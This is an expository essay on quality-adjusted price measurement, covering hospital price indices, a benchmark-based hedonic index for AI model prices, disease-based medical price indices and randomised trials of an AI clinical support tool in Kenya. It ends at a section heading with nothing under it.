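Many of AI's possible benefits are cheap to provide. Software that catches dangerous clauses for a few cents per contract would count as only a few cents of extra quality. If the firm then drops the senior lawyer's sign-off because the software does the job just as well, the rule for cars, applied to contracts, would subtract the cost of the lawyer's time from quality and show a price increase. It is also hard to divide the cost of a technology with many uses. Dauda and colleagues give the example of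 an MRI scanner, which improves diagnosis across many illnesses. A hospital that pays one fee for an AI system used in every department has the same difficulty.

### Adjusting hospital prices

From 2008 to 2016, the BLS adjusted some hospital prices with process measures, such as the share of heart attack patients given aspirin at discharge. It assumed that a 1% better score was worth 1% of the price. According to Matsumoto, nobody knew what the real relationship was. The measures also stopped being informative as many hospitals got close to 100%, and Medicare dropped them.

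Matsumoto, a BLS economist, tried to estimate how much hospitals with better scores spend. A plain comparison would mislead, because patients do not choose hospitals at random and sicker patients may end up in particular ones. Matsumoto therefore used an ambulance-based method from a study by Doyle and colleagues. In areas with several ambulance companies, dispatchers usually assign them by rotation, and each company tends to favour certain hospitals. The choice of company is therefore close to random, but it affects where the patient ends up.

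The data covered about 371,000 emergency admissions of older Medicare patients between 2010 and 2015. Matsumoto built three quality scores, based on patients' satisfaction, deaths and readmissions within 30 days, and process measures. Hospitals that did one standard deviation better on every satisfaction measure had about 6.5% higher costs, and for deaths and readmissions the difference was about 5.5%. For process measures it was about 1%, which could easily be due to chance.

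Matsumoto then used the first two results to adjust the official price index for hospital inpatients. Between December 2009 and December 2016, the unadjusted index rose by 2.15% a year. It rose by 1.96% a year when adjusted for satisfaction and by 1.89% when adjusted for deaths and readmissions. But when satisfaction scores fell in late 2015, the satisfaction-adjusted index rose faster than the official one.

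These corrections are small, although on US hospital spending of about $1.2 trillion in 2018 they would add $2 billion to $3 billion to real output each year. The method improves on the usual cost-based approach by valuing a better score at what hospitals in general spend to achieve it, so a hospital that improves at no extra cost still gets credit. But the credit is based on the cost of preventing deaths, not on what the lives are worth to the patients. Matsumoto acknowledges that cost-based figures generally understate the value to consumers, and indices that value the health gained usually show much larger improvements.

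The scores may also be misleading. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that do badly on some of them, which gives hospitals a reason to admit patients and code diagnoses selectively. Matsumoto cites a study that found only about half of the improvement under Medicare's readmissions scheme was real. The ambulance method provides little evidence about patients who choose their hospital in advance. Matsumoto also had only each patient's county, which may be too coarse to remove all the selection bias.

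### A price index for AI services

Organisations that adopt AI are themselves buying a service whose quality changes quickly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute calculated both matched-model and hedonic indices for it. He collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models that businesses rent by the token, a fragment of text, between February 2024 and August 2026. He measured quality by combining results from 64 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one capability score per model. The statistical model comes from educational testing:

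logit(s) = a(θ − d) + error

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks run on both older and newer models served as anchors to link the two generations.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model indices of the price per token fell by about 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The matched-model indices missed most of the decline because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They instead release a better one at a similar price, and a matched-model index cannot include the new model until its second month on sale.

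Zhu split the hedonic figure into two parts. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability also rose, by an amount worth 0.58 a year at the going price for capability. The quality-adjusted change is therefore 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, and the entire decline comes from the benchmark scores.

Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the index in February, and the small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. A single annual rate therefore describes this period poorly and is no basis for a forecast. Zhu uses list prices, which leave out discounts, and the main index weights every listing equally, however many customers use it.

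In the first version of the paper, the index ran to August 2026 and fell by 0.73 a year. August was the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the two sources covered different sets of listings. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the fall in August came from the change of source, and moved the end of the period to July after seeing the data.

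All of these rates are much lower than the 94% a year in Korinek and McKelvey's deflator. That deflator follows the cheapest model at a given score, while Zhu averaged across the market, and the periods and tests also differ. When Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, prices fell 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The choice of method matters for official statistics because the BLS uses matched models to price software in the consumer price index, and some economists have proposed using benchmark scores to adjust those prices.

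### Right ranking, wrong distances

Zhu then checked the capability scores, because a model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training will score higher on it than its real ability warrants. Six of the nine anchor benchmarks that Zhu could test worked differently for models released in different years. Such contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between the models could too, so the test does not prove contamination. Zhu recalculated everything without those six benchmarks.

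The ranking of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The price index changed a great deal, as the annual falls in log price show. The rows differ in how Zhu allowed for the uncertainty in each model's score:

| Treatment of uncertain scores | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
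| Pull uncertain scores towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Use the scores as they are | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Dropping the six benchmarks cuts the rate by more than half in the last two rows. The drop in the first row is smaller and could be due to chance. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct, so the quality-adjusted decline could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, or 29% to 59%. The hedonic index fell faster than the matched-model index in every row, but without the six benchmarks the data do not firmly establish the gap.

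The rate changed because the remaining benchmarks spaced the models differently. On the unadjusted scores, one standard deviation of capability went with a difference of 1.00 in log price when Zhu used all ten anchors, but only 0.48 without the six. The total gain in capability stayed at roughly 1.5 standard deviations, so multiplying it by about half the price gave about half the improvement in value.

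Any organisation that grades its work can find that two reasonable marking schemes agree on a ranking but disagree on the size of an improvement. Suppose an advice line scores its old AI tool at 60, a new one at 70 and its best human adviser at 90, while a second, equally reasonable scheme gives 60, 85 and 90. Either scheme would do for choosing a tool, because both put the three in the same order. But the new tool closes a third of the gap between the old tool and the adviser on the first scheme, and five sixths on the second. A manager who wants to know how much the service has improved needs the differences between scores to be right, and checking that two graders agree on the ranking doesn't establish that.

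### From tokens to finished tasks

A customer who pays less per token may still pay more for a finished job, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer. Zhu therefore also multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of test tasks. Of the three resulting indices, two rose, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and one fell by 0.48, but all the intervals included zero. The data neither establish nor rule out a quality-adjusted decline in the price of a completed task.

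The token counts were the main weakness. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had measured them only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. Zhu's data also include few of the models behind an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, of the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They tracked the cheapest way to reach that level, which an organisation tied to one supplier may not be able to use.

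An organisation that wants this figure for its own work can record the tokens and cost of each case from the day it adopts the tool. It should also record staff time spent on checking and any repeat attempts, since an answer that an adviser has to redo doesn't complete the task, even if it cost little.

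## Pricing the treatment of a disease

Pricing AI by the finished task instead of the token has an older counterpart in health economics. Patients want to recover, and they care about the cost of the whole recovery because they seldom want visits, scans or hospital days for their own sake. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare made this point in a 1967 report, and in the same year Anne Scitovsky published a study of how the cost of treating selected illnesses had changed since 1951. Later economists built on this idea with disease-based price indices, which track the price of treating a condition instead of the price of each visit, test or drug.

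### The treated condition as the unit

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental Disease-Based Price Indexes* gives depression as an example. In the 1990s, new antidepressants allowed doctors to treat it with fewer therapy sessions. Suppose that treating one patient used to take 12 sessions at $100 each, and now takes four sessions at $105 each and $300 worth of drugs. An index that follows the price of a session would rise 5%, even though the cost of treating the patient has fallen 40%, from $1,200 to $720.

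The basic disease-based index for a condition d is

index = c(d, now) / c(d, then)

where c is average spending per patient with the condition in a year, including visits, tests, hospital stays and drugs. Dividing the growth in spending by this index gives the growth in the number of patients treated, so that number is the measure of output. An unnecessary scan raises output if the statistician counts scans. Here it makes treatment more expensive and leaves output unchanged, which seems right.

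Statisticians widely agree that the unit of medical output should be the completed treatment. *Adjusting the Measurement of the Output of the Medical Sector for Quality* (Hall, 2015) lists the European Union's statistical office, a British government review, a US National Academies panel and the OECD among those who recommend this. Most official figures still use the single service as the unit.

### Two American versions

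The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, has published spending by disease in a supplementary account since 2015. *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector* (Ackley, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the account now covers spending, the price of treatment and output for about 260 conditions. The BEA combines a survey of about 30,000 people a year with billions of insurance claims, because the survey alone includes very few people with a rare illness such as cystic fibrosis. In September 2023 it also began to subtract drug makers' rebates from the raw prices, which cut its estimate of health spending in 2020 by $158 billion, or 5.3%, according to *Healthcare*, its news page on these statistics.

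The BLS has experimental monthly indices that run from January 1999 to 2020. It takes prices from its regular price surveys and uses a household survey to estimate how many visits, prescriptions and hospital stays each disease involves. It publishes two versions because one visit often deals with several illnesses. If a patient sees a doctor about both diabetes and back pain, one version counts a whole visit towards each illness and the other divides the visit between them.

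Neither agency adjusts these indices for quality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that it has no reliable data on how far medical spending heals people or prevents disease.

Pricing the treatment of a disease without adjusting for quality can make the measurement worse. Between 2000 and 2019, the BEA's disease-based index rose 1.4% a year faster than general inflation, while the official index of health prices rose only 0.45% a year faster. Ackley and colleagues attribute the gap largely to new and expensive treatments. The official index tracks a fixed basket, so it does not rise when patients switch to a more expensive new drug. The disease-based index does, because the switch raises the cost per patient. If the new drug also works better, the disease-based index includes the extra cost but not the benefit.

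The BLS indices mostly grew more slowly than the agency's conventional index between 1999 and April 2015. Dauda and colleagues note that these indices are biased downward. One likely reason is that the BLS updates the number of services used to treat each illness but keeps its usual prices for them, so it may miss a shift to a more expensive drug or a more elaborate visit.

### Adding quality to the index

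Economists mainly use one of two methods to bring quality in. One subtracts the value of the health gained from the cost of treatment:

index = (S₁ − V × ΔH) / S₀

S₀ and S₁ are the old and new cost per patient, ΔH is the extra health the new treatment produces, and V is the dollar value of a year of healthy life. Researchers usually measure health in years of life or in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in perfect health as one and a year with a disability as less. The result is how much a patient would have to spend, relative to the old cost, to be as well off as before. Because V comes from outside the medical market, the method works even when insurance keeps what patients pay from reflecting what they gain, whereas hedonic indices fail in that case.

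The other method divides the cost by the share of patients who reach some good result, such as survival or remission:

index = (S₁ / σ₁) / (S₀ / σ₀)

where σ is the success rate. It gives the change in the cost per success.

Suppose the cost of treating a serious illness rises from $10,000 to $11,000 a patient, and survival rises from 80% to 85%. The extra survivors live one more year on average, so the gain is 0.05 years of life per patient.

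| Index | Calculation | Result | Real output per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 11,000 / 10,000 | 1.10 | no change |
| Cost per survivor | 12,941 / 12,500 | 1.035 | up 6% |
| Value of health, $50,000 a year | (11,000 − 2,500) / 10,000 | 0.85 | up 29% |
| Value of health, $100,000 a year | (11,000 − 5,000) / 10,000 | 0.60 | up 83% |

The price of the same treatment has risen by a tenth or fallen by two fifths, depending on the row of the table. The cost-per-survivor index is only slightly below the unadjusted one because it values each extra survivor at $12,941, the average cost of producing one. Few people would value a year of life that low.

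Researchers sometimes prefer cost per success because they do not have to choose a value for life. Dauda and colleagues object that the formula implies one anyway, with no economic basis. They add that the average cost is too low even as a market price, since doctors tend to do the cheap and effective things first and each further gain in health costs more than the last. The method also requires a guess about what would have happened without treatment. If 40 of every 100 patients in the example would have survived untreated, treatment used to save 40 people and now saves 45. The index is then 0.98 instead of 1.035, which means the price has fallen.

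The choice of formula can reverse the result for real treatments too. Ackley and colleagues give figures for Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug that arrived in 2014. It cost $105,488, compared with $81,211 for the older drug interferon, and raised patients' expected quality-adjusted life-years from 8.28 to 9.4. If each of those years is valued at only $50,000, the value-based index is 0.61, a fall of 39%, but the cost per quality-adjusted life-year rises by 14%.

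### Indices below zero

The value-based index has no lower limit. In the worked example, it reaches zero when a life-year is worth $220,000 and falls to −0.15 at $250,000. An index of −0.15 means that the patient would have to get the old treatment free and receive $1,500 in cash to be as well off as with the new one.

The index falls below zero whenever the health gained is worth more than the new treatment costs, which happens easily with cheap, effective drugs. Ackley and colleagues imagine someone with high cholesterol who could expect to live 10 years on a $1,000 medicine in 1980 and 15 years on $2,000 of statins in 2015. If each added year of life is worth $50,000, the index is (2,000 − 250,000) / 1,000 = −248. Dividing spending by a negative index does not give a sensible figure for output.

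Dauda and colleagues get round the problem by recalculating the index every year and multiplying the yearly changes together, so that each year's gain is set against that year's costs. Another option is to pool many conditions, because total spending is then large relative to any one improvement. A third is to move the health gain into the denominator:

index = S₁ / (S₀ + V × ΔH)

In the example, this formula gives 0.49 at $250,000 a life-year. At $100,000 it gives 0.73, whereas the other formula gives 0.60. Dauda and colleagues consider the two formulas equally valid in theory, so two economists who agree about the costs, the health gain and the value of life could still report falls of 27% and 40%.

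### From heart attacks to the whole sector

David Cutler and three colleagues introduced the value-based method in *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998), a study of heart attacks among Medicare patients from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s. In Hall's account, spending in the 90 days after an attack rose from $11,500 to $18,000, and patients' life expectancy rose by about a year. Cutler's team valued the added year at $8,600 to $86,000, depending on the assumptions. An index of treatment costs without a quality adjustment rose 2.3% a year, while their cost-of-living index fell about 1.5% a year.

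The fall looks small beside later estimates because the team divided the net gain by patients' whole income rather than by the cost of treatment. In the worked example, valuing a life-year at $50,000 gives a net gain of $1,500, which is 15% of the old treatment cost but only 3% of a $50,000 income. Dauda and colleagues cite a recalculation based on treatment cost, which gives a fall of about 14.4% a year when a life-year is valued at $25,000.

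Dauda and colleagues then applied several methods to the same patients. They used claims for about 830,000 cases of heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia among older Medicare patients from 2001 to 2014, and adjusted for age, sex and other recorded illnesses. The table gives annual price changes relative to general inflation, with outcomes measured over 60 days. A success means surviving 60 days without an unplanned return to hospital. Cost per success is calculated on the assumption that 20% of patients would have had a success without treatment.

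| Condition | Unadjusted | Cost per success | Value of health, $100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.1% | −1.8% | −10.5% |
| Heart failure | +1.5% | +0.6% | −2.1% |
| Pneumonia | +0.9% | −0.3% | −10.0% |

The value-based index fell 7.4% a year, averaged over the three conditions. Hedonic indices for heart attack and heart failure hardly differed from the unadjusted ones. Dauda and colleagues suspect that hospitals improved in ways that do not appear in claims data, such as treating heart attacks faster and coordinating staff better. Many of the improvements cost very little.

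To see whether the pattern held more widely, they used a registry of 7,287 cost-effectiveness studies kept at Tufts Medical Center, each comparing a new treatment with the one it would replace. The median new treatment raised the cost per quality-adjusted life-year by 4%. The median price fell by 21% under the value-based formula at $100,000 a year. The mean index was −1.17, so negative prices are common among new treatments.

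In the 2022 version of this work, Dauda and colleagues combined more than 8,000 such studies with data on how fast new treatments spread. Official statistics show medical prices rising 0.53% a year faster than general inflation between 2000 and 2017. Adjusted for quality, they fell by 1.33% a year. The estimate assumes that treatments do as much good in ordinary clinics as in the published studies, which may be optimistic.

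*A Satellite Account for Health in the United States* (Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) uses health outcomes in the population instead. It divides the spending and health of Americans aged 65 and over among 80 conditions for 1999 to 2012. Medical productivity grew by 1.5% a year overall. It grew very quickly in care for heart and circulatory disease, while care for muscle, bone and joint problems cost a lot and did not improve outcomes.

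The National Bureau of Economic Research, which first circulated the study, reports in *The Benefits of Recent Medical Treatment Changes Have Outweighed Their Costs* that changes in treatment added $58,000 to lifetime costs per person and that the value of the benefits rose by $113,000. In a talk on the account, Cutler (2022) instead treats about $110,000 as the gain after costs. The arithmetic supports Cutler's version. His team credited care with about 1.7 extra quality-adjusted years, which are worth $170,000 at $100,000 each, or $112,000 after subtracting the $58,000 in costs.

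To produce an estimate that a statistical agency could update quickly, Ackley and colleagues adjusted the BEA's index using national life expectancy, which rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 78.8 in 2019. With the prevalence of illness held constant, lifetime spending per person rose from $512,877 to $673,483. In their central estimate, quality-adjusted prices fell 1.29% a year relative to general inflation. Applying this adjustment to the official figures for health care and social assistance raises productivity growth from 0.16% to 1.69% a year.

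That is very close to the 1.33% that Dauda and colleagues got from cost-effectiveness studies. The economist Abe Dunn worked on both estimates, but the data are largely different, so the agreement is some evidence that they are right. The evidence is weaker given the full set of estimates in the 2026 paper, which range from a rise of 0.2% a year to a fall of 7.6%.

### How much of the gain belongs to medicine

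Much of that range comes from different assumptions about how much of the health gain medical care produced, which is the only part a medical price index should include. Cutler and colleagues credited treatment in 1998 with all of the improvement after heart attacks. In a 2006 study of all US medical spending from 1960 to 2000, a team he led credited care with half of the gain in life expectancy. Ackley and colleagues' central estimate credits care with 130% of the gain, after reducing the years gained by 30% because people spend some of them in poor health.

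A share above 100% is possible if people would have become less healthy without better care. In Cutler's account of the elderly, quality-adjusted life expectancy rose by 1.0 years, but would have risen by 1.7 if obesity and other conditions had not become more common. Ackley and colleagues thought the correction should be smaller for the whole population, which is younger, and chose 30% as their preferred estimate and 60% as an alternative.

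This choice can determine whether the index rises or falls. At $100,000 a life-year, their index rises 0.21% a year with no correction for worsening health, but falls 0.22% with the 30% correction and 0.69% with the 60% correction. If only half the gain were credited to care, as in the 2006 study, the same formula would give a rise of 0.86% a year. With that half credit, prices would still rise 0.54% a year at $150,000 a life-year, slightly faster than in the official index.

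Dividing the gain among diseases is even harder. A patient may die with both kidney failure and heart disease, and no record shows how much each contributed. Cutler's team matched people who had a condition with similar people who did not, and treated the difference in spending and health as the effect of the condition. They then moved part of the total from diseases to their causes, such as from heart disease to high cholesterol. They also had to assume that, apart from these known risk factors, treating one disease does not change how common the others are. Cutler reports that the results generally agree with simulation models for heart disease and for lung and bowel cancer, but that the account's causes of death differ greatly from the official ones.

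The effect of treatment on survival is easier to identify in acute illness. If more patients survive the first weeks after a heart attack, hospital care is the most plausible reason. Dauda and colleagues therefore counted only changes in survival within 30, 60 or 90 days, and assumed that anyone who lived past that point had the same prospects as survivors in 2001. This leaves out any later benefit but makes it safer to attribute the measured gains to hospital care.

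Economists can also price the result that medical evidence predicts for a treatment, without looking at what happened to the patients. A study of depression in the 1990s, which Hall reviews, grouped patients by the treatment they received and asked a panel of clinicians how likely each group was to recover. The cost per expected recovery fell by 2 to 3% a year. For bowel cancer drugs, the average price of treatment rose by 2,600% between 1998 and 2005, while an index that allowed for what the newer drugs added to patients' lives fell slightly. Such studies don't have to assume how much of a change in patients' health is due to medicine. But they need detailed treatment records and a medical model for every disease, and they don't measure whether real patients did as well as expected.

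### Deaths without disability

Many studies count only deaths because they are easier to count than disability. Hall shows the effect of this choice with a calculation for all US medicine between 2000 and 2012. He credits care with half of any change in death rates, values a life saved at about $8.7 million and subtracts the rise in spending. All amounts are per head of population.

| Disease group | Deaths per 100,000, 2000 and 2012 | Rise in spending | Net value |
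|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 334.6 and 250.8 | $221 | +$3,405 |
| Cancers | 201.3 and 190.4 | $178 | +$293 |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 4.9 and 4.4 | $323 | −$301 |
| Nervous system and senses | 32.3 and 46.6 | $214 | −$833 |
| Mental illness | 16.4 and 47.1 | $116 | −$1,444 |
| All diseases | 854.0 and 810.2 | $2,872 | −$977 |

These figures make heart care look very successful and most other medicine look like a waste of money, because they count only the benefit of preventing death. Knee replacements help people walk, so the table includes all of their cost and none of their benefit. The rate of knee replacements in the US nearly doubled between 1997 and 2010. Global estimates of the burden of disease suggest that Americans lost nearly as many years of healthy life to disability in 2010 as to early death.

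The large loss for mental illness is also doubtful. Most deaths in that category are from dementia, and doctors may have become more willing to put dementia on death certificates. The calculation attributes half of the increase to medical care. It also doesn't adjust for the ageing of the population, which raises death rates however good the care is.

These areas of medicine can still do poorly when disability is counted. Cutler's team measured quality of life from survey answers about daily tasks, mobility, sight, hearing and social life, and found that mental health and musculoskeletal care were the notable failures among the elderly. This measure may miss some benefits, since relief from pain or low mood affects it only if people can then do more. Much of the extra spending may also have achieved little.

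### Unfinished and useless treatment

Official guidelines define a unit of medical output as a full course of treatment. The BEA's unit is a patient with a condition in a calendar year, whether or not the treatment is finished. Someone who has two strokes in a year counts once, and someone whose treatment continues into the next year counts twice. BEA researchers found that using calendar years made no difference to overall medical inflation.

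A bigger problem is that patients who got inadequate or pointless treatment count as much as those who got good treatment. Hall cites a study in which half of all episodes of major depression involved care that did not follow guidelines. In another, 22% of Medicare patients with low-risk back pain had scans that guidelines advise against, and 47% of surgery patients had unnecessary heart tests beforehand. An estimated 20% to 30% of US health spending does nothing for health.

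The disease-based index accounts correctly for useless tests but not for care that stops too soon. If a clinic gives 100 depressed patients one short appointment each instead of a full course of therapy, spending per patient falls sharply while the number of patients stays the same, so the index shows a large price cut. An AI tool that made short appointments very cheap could produce the same pattern, and only an outcome measure, such as remission, would distinguish it from a real saving.

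### Benefits that arrive late

In the worked example, each extra survivor lived one more year. If they live three more years instead, the gain is 0.15 years per patient, and the index, with a year of life valued at $50,000, is 0.35 instead of 0.85. It takes at least three years to find out whether they do. Researchers who want a current figure have to make an assumption about survival in the later years, as Dauda and colleagues did, or leave those years out.

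Much medical spending is also an investment in health decades ahead. In the data that Ackley and colleagues used, 53% of the growth in lifetime spending came before age 65, but 85% of the gain in life expectancy came after it. An index that covers only the elderly therefore includes most of the benefit and less than half of the cost. With the same assumptions, the index falls by 2.09% a year for people over 65 and by 0.69% for the whole population. Ackley and colleagues think this is probably because the benefits of treatment in middle age appear in old age, though it could also mean that care for younger people is less productive.

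National life expectancy also responds slowly. A blood pressure drug that people begin taking this year prevents strokes over the next 20 years, so its cost enters the index long before most of its effect. Economists can forecast the effect from patients' risk factors with a disease model. Researchers who studied diabetes care at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, did this by converting changes in patients' heart risk into expected years of life, but they left out other benefits such as avoided amputations.

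### The value of a life-year

Economists mostly infer the value of life from the choices people make about risk, such as how much extra pay workers want for a more dangerous job. US estimates of the value of a whole life run from $6 million to $20 million. For a single healthy year, Ackley and colleagues consider $150,000 a low estimate, while many studies use $100,000 or $50,000 to be cautious.

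The value placed on a year of life has a very large effect on the estimated price change. For the three acute conditions, Dauda and colleagues found that prices fell 3.1% a year at $50,000, 7.4% at $100,000 and 12.0% at $150,000. In the 2026 paper's preferred scenario, prices fell 0.22% a year at $100,000 and 4.39% at $250,000. Where care has improved a lot, as it did for heart attacks, the value chosen affects the size of the change more than its direction. Where the gains are modest, it can also determine whether the price rises or falls.

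Ackley and colleagues also report the extra spending per quality-adjusted year gained, which does not depend on V. It ranges from about $72,000 to $115,000, depending on how much of the gain they credit to care. Readers can compare this with what they think such a year is worth. Publishing this figure first seems more honest, because the rate of price change depends on V without showing it.

### Generalising from heart disease

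Hall found six studies or sets of studies that used observed outcomes, and four were about heart and circulatory disease or the risk of it. This is understandable, because heart attacks have a clear date, often kill and have well-documented treatments. Heart attacks are also where medicine improved most. Without heart and circulatory disease, the total in Hall's table would be a loss of more than $4,000 a person.

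Broader studies give a more mixed picture. A 2014 study of 30 chronic conditions, which included disability, found that health gains were worth more than the cost of treatment for only a few conditions, though the net value across all 30 was slightly positive. According to Ackley and colleagues, a 2024 study of 13 conditions found that quality-adjusted prices rose because patents kept many of the new drugs expensive. The same researchers projected that prices would fall substantially for 12 of the 13 once the patents expired. An average for all of medicine is a poor guide to any one part of it, because the health gained for the money spent varies widely between conditions such as heart disease and back pain. AI tools for treating those conditions would therefore have very different baselines.

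### More diagnoses and better averages

All these indices divide by the number of people with a diagnosis, and that number depends on what doctors write down. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with a recorded disease, and 100 of them die in a year. The next year it starts recording mild cases it used to leave out, which adds 250 patients, of whom 5 die. The clinic spends $10,000 on each of the original patients, as before, and $2,000 on each new one, with no effect on their health.

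| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded patients | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Deaths among them | 100 | 105 |
| Death rate | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total spending | $10,000,000 | $10,500,000 |
| Spending per patient | $10,000 | $8,400 |

Mortality has fallen by 1.6 percentage points although treatment has not improved. The basic index is 0.84 and spending has grown by 5%, so real output appears to be up 25%. Adding a quality adjustment makes the error larger. If each apparent survivor is credited with one year of life valued at $100,000, the index falls to (8,400 − 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.68, and output appears to be up 54%.

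Ackley and colleagues acknowledge that records often give the same code to severe and less severe cases of a disease, which can hide changes in severity. Their correction for worsening health can go wrong for the same reason. If doctors record more mild disease, the population looks sicker and the average patient looks healthier, and the method counts the second change as an effect of medical care. Cutler's team tried to limit this by scaling the diagnoses in insurance claims to match what people told a national health survey. But people can usually report only illnesses a doctor has told them about, so a general rise in diagnosis would affect the survey too. Increased diagnosis could therefore explain some of the difference between 1.0 and 1.7 years, although obesity did become more common.

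AI scribes, which may already be raising coding intensity, could cause this kind of change quickly. Risk adjustment does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Recording more illnesses makes patients look sicker, so the same survival rate looks like better care. This problem affects acute events such as heart attacks less, because few of them go unrecorded.

The safest check uses a group whose membership does not depend on a diagnosis. With 10,000 people on the clinic's list and 105 deaths from the disease in each year, the rate is 1.05% both times. Following the original 1,000 patients would also work if the clinic compared them with a group chosen by the same rules the year before. But the rate for the whole list changes very little even when care improves. If better treatment saved 10 of the original patients, their death rate would fall from 10% to 9%, but the rate for the list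 would fall only from 1.05% to 0.95%, a change that a single clinic could not tell from chance.

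## Randomised trials of AI in medical care

A randomised trial largely removes the problem of deciding how much of an improvement in health to credit to medical care. Economists who build disease-based price indices have credited care with anything from half of the improvement to more than all of it. If researchers randomly assign patients to be seen with or without an AI tool, the two groups should differ only by chance and by the tool, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance is the tool's effect. A trial can also guard against the errors that extra diagnoses cause by enrolling patients before the visit, because a tool that prompts clinicians to record more illness then cannot change which patients are counted.

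Few trials of generative AI have used patients' health as the main outcome. Researchers studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work in Kenya, twice in the same clinics within six months. The 2025 study relied mainly on graded notes, while the trial published in 2026 followed patients for two weeks. Comparing the two is an unusually good way to test how far graded notes can stand in for patient outcomes.

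### Grading the notes at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a supervised year as interns, see most of the patients. AI Consult is software that works inside the clinics' electronic record. When an officer finishes a field, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow comes with advice the officer may ignore, and red comes with a warning the officer has to acknowledge, though the officer still makes every decision.

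*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the tool existed, scored the records of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

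From March, once Penda had begun coaching officers to use the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These reductions are relative; the paper's other figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it.

Errors in taking the history fell most, by 32%, and Donabedian's question of whether an assessor is rating the care or the record of it matters most for these errors. An officer who asks about allergies but does not type the answer will score better once the software prompts her to type it, although the patient's care is the same. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. They also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, so they may have examined patients more thoroughly.

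When two physicians scored the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement like this makes a difference between groups harder to detect but does not create one. When two OpenAI models graded the records instead, the measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law could explain the larger fall, because a language model had also been advising the officers on the notes. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI and Penda staff wrote it.

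Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calls also showed that patients who had received a medicine the raters thought inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A clinic that judged its officers by such calls could therefore reward bad prescribing.

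### Following the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial. It ran from April to July 2025 in all 16 clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, of whom 52 had the tool. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event.

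The same panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the panel did not know who had used the tool. The table gives odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the tool. For rare events, it is close to the ratio of the risks with and without the tool.

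| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Better rating for the diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Better rating for completeness of the notes | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

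The notes were clearly better with the tool. The trial did not establish that patients were.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

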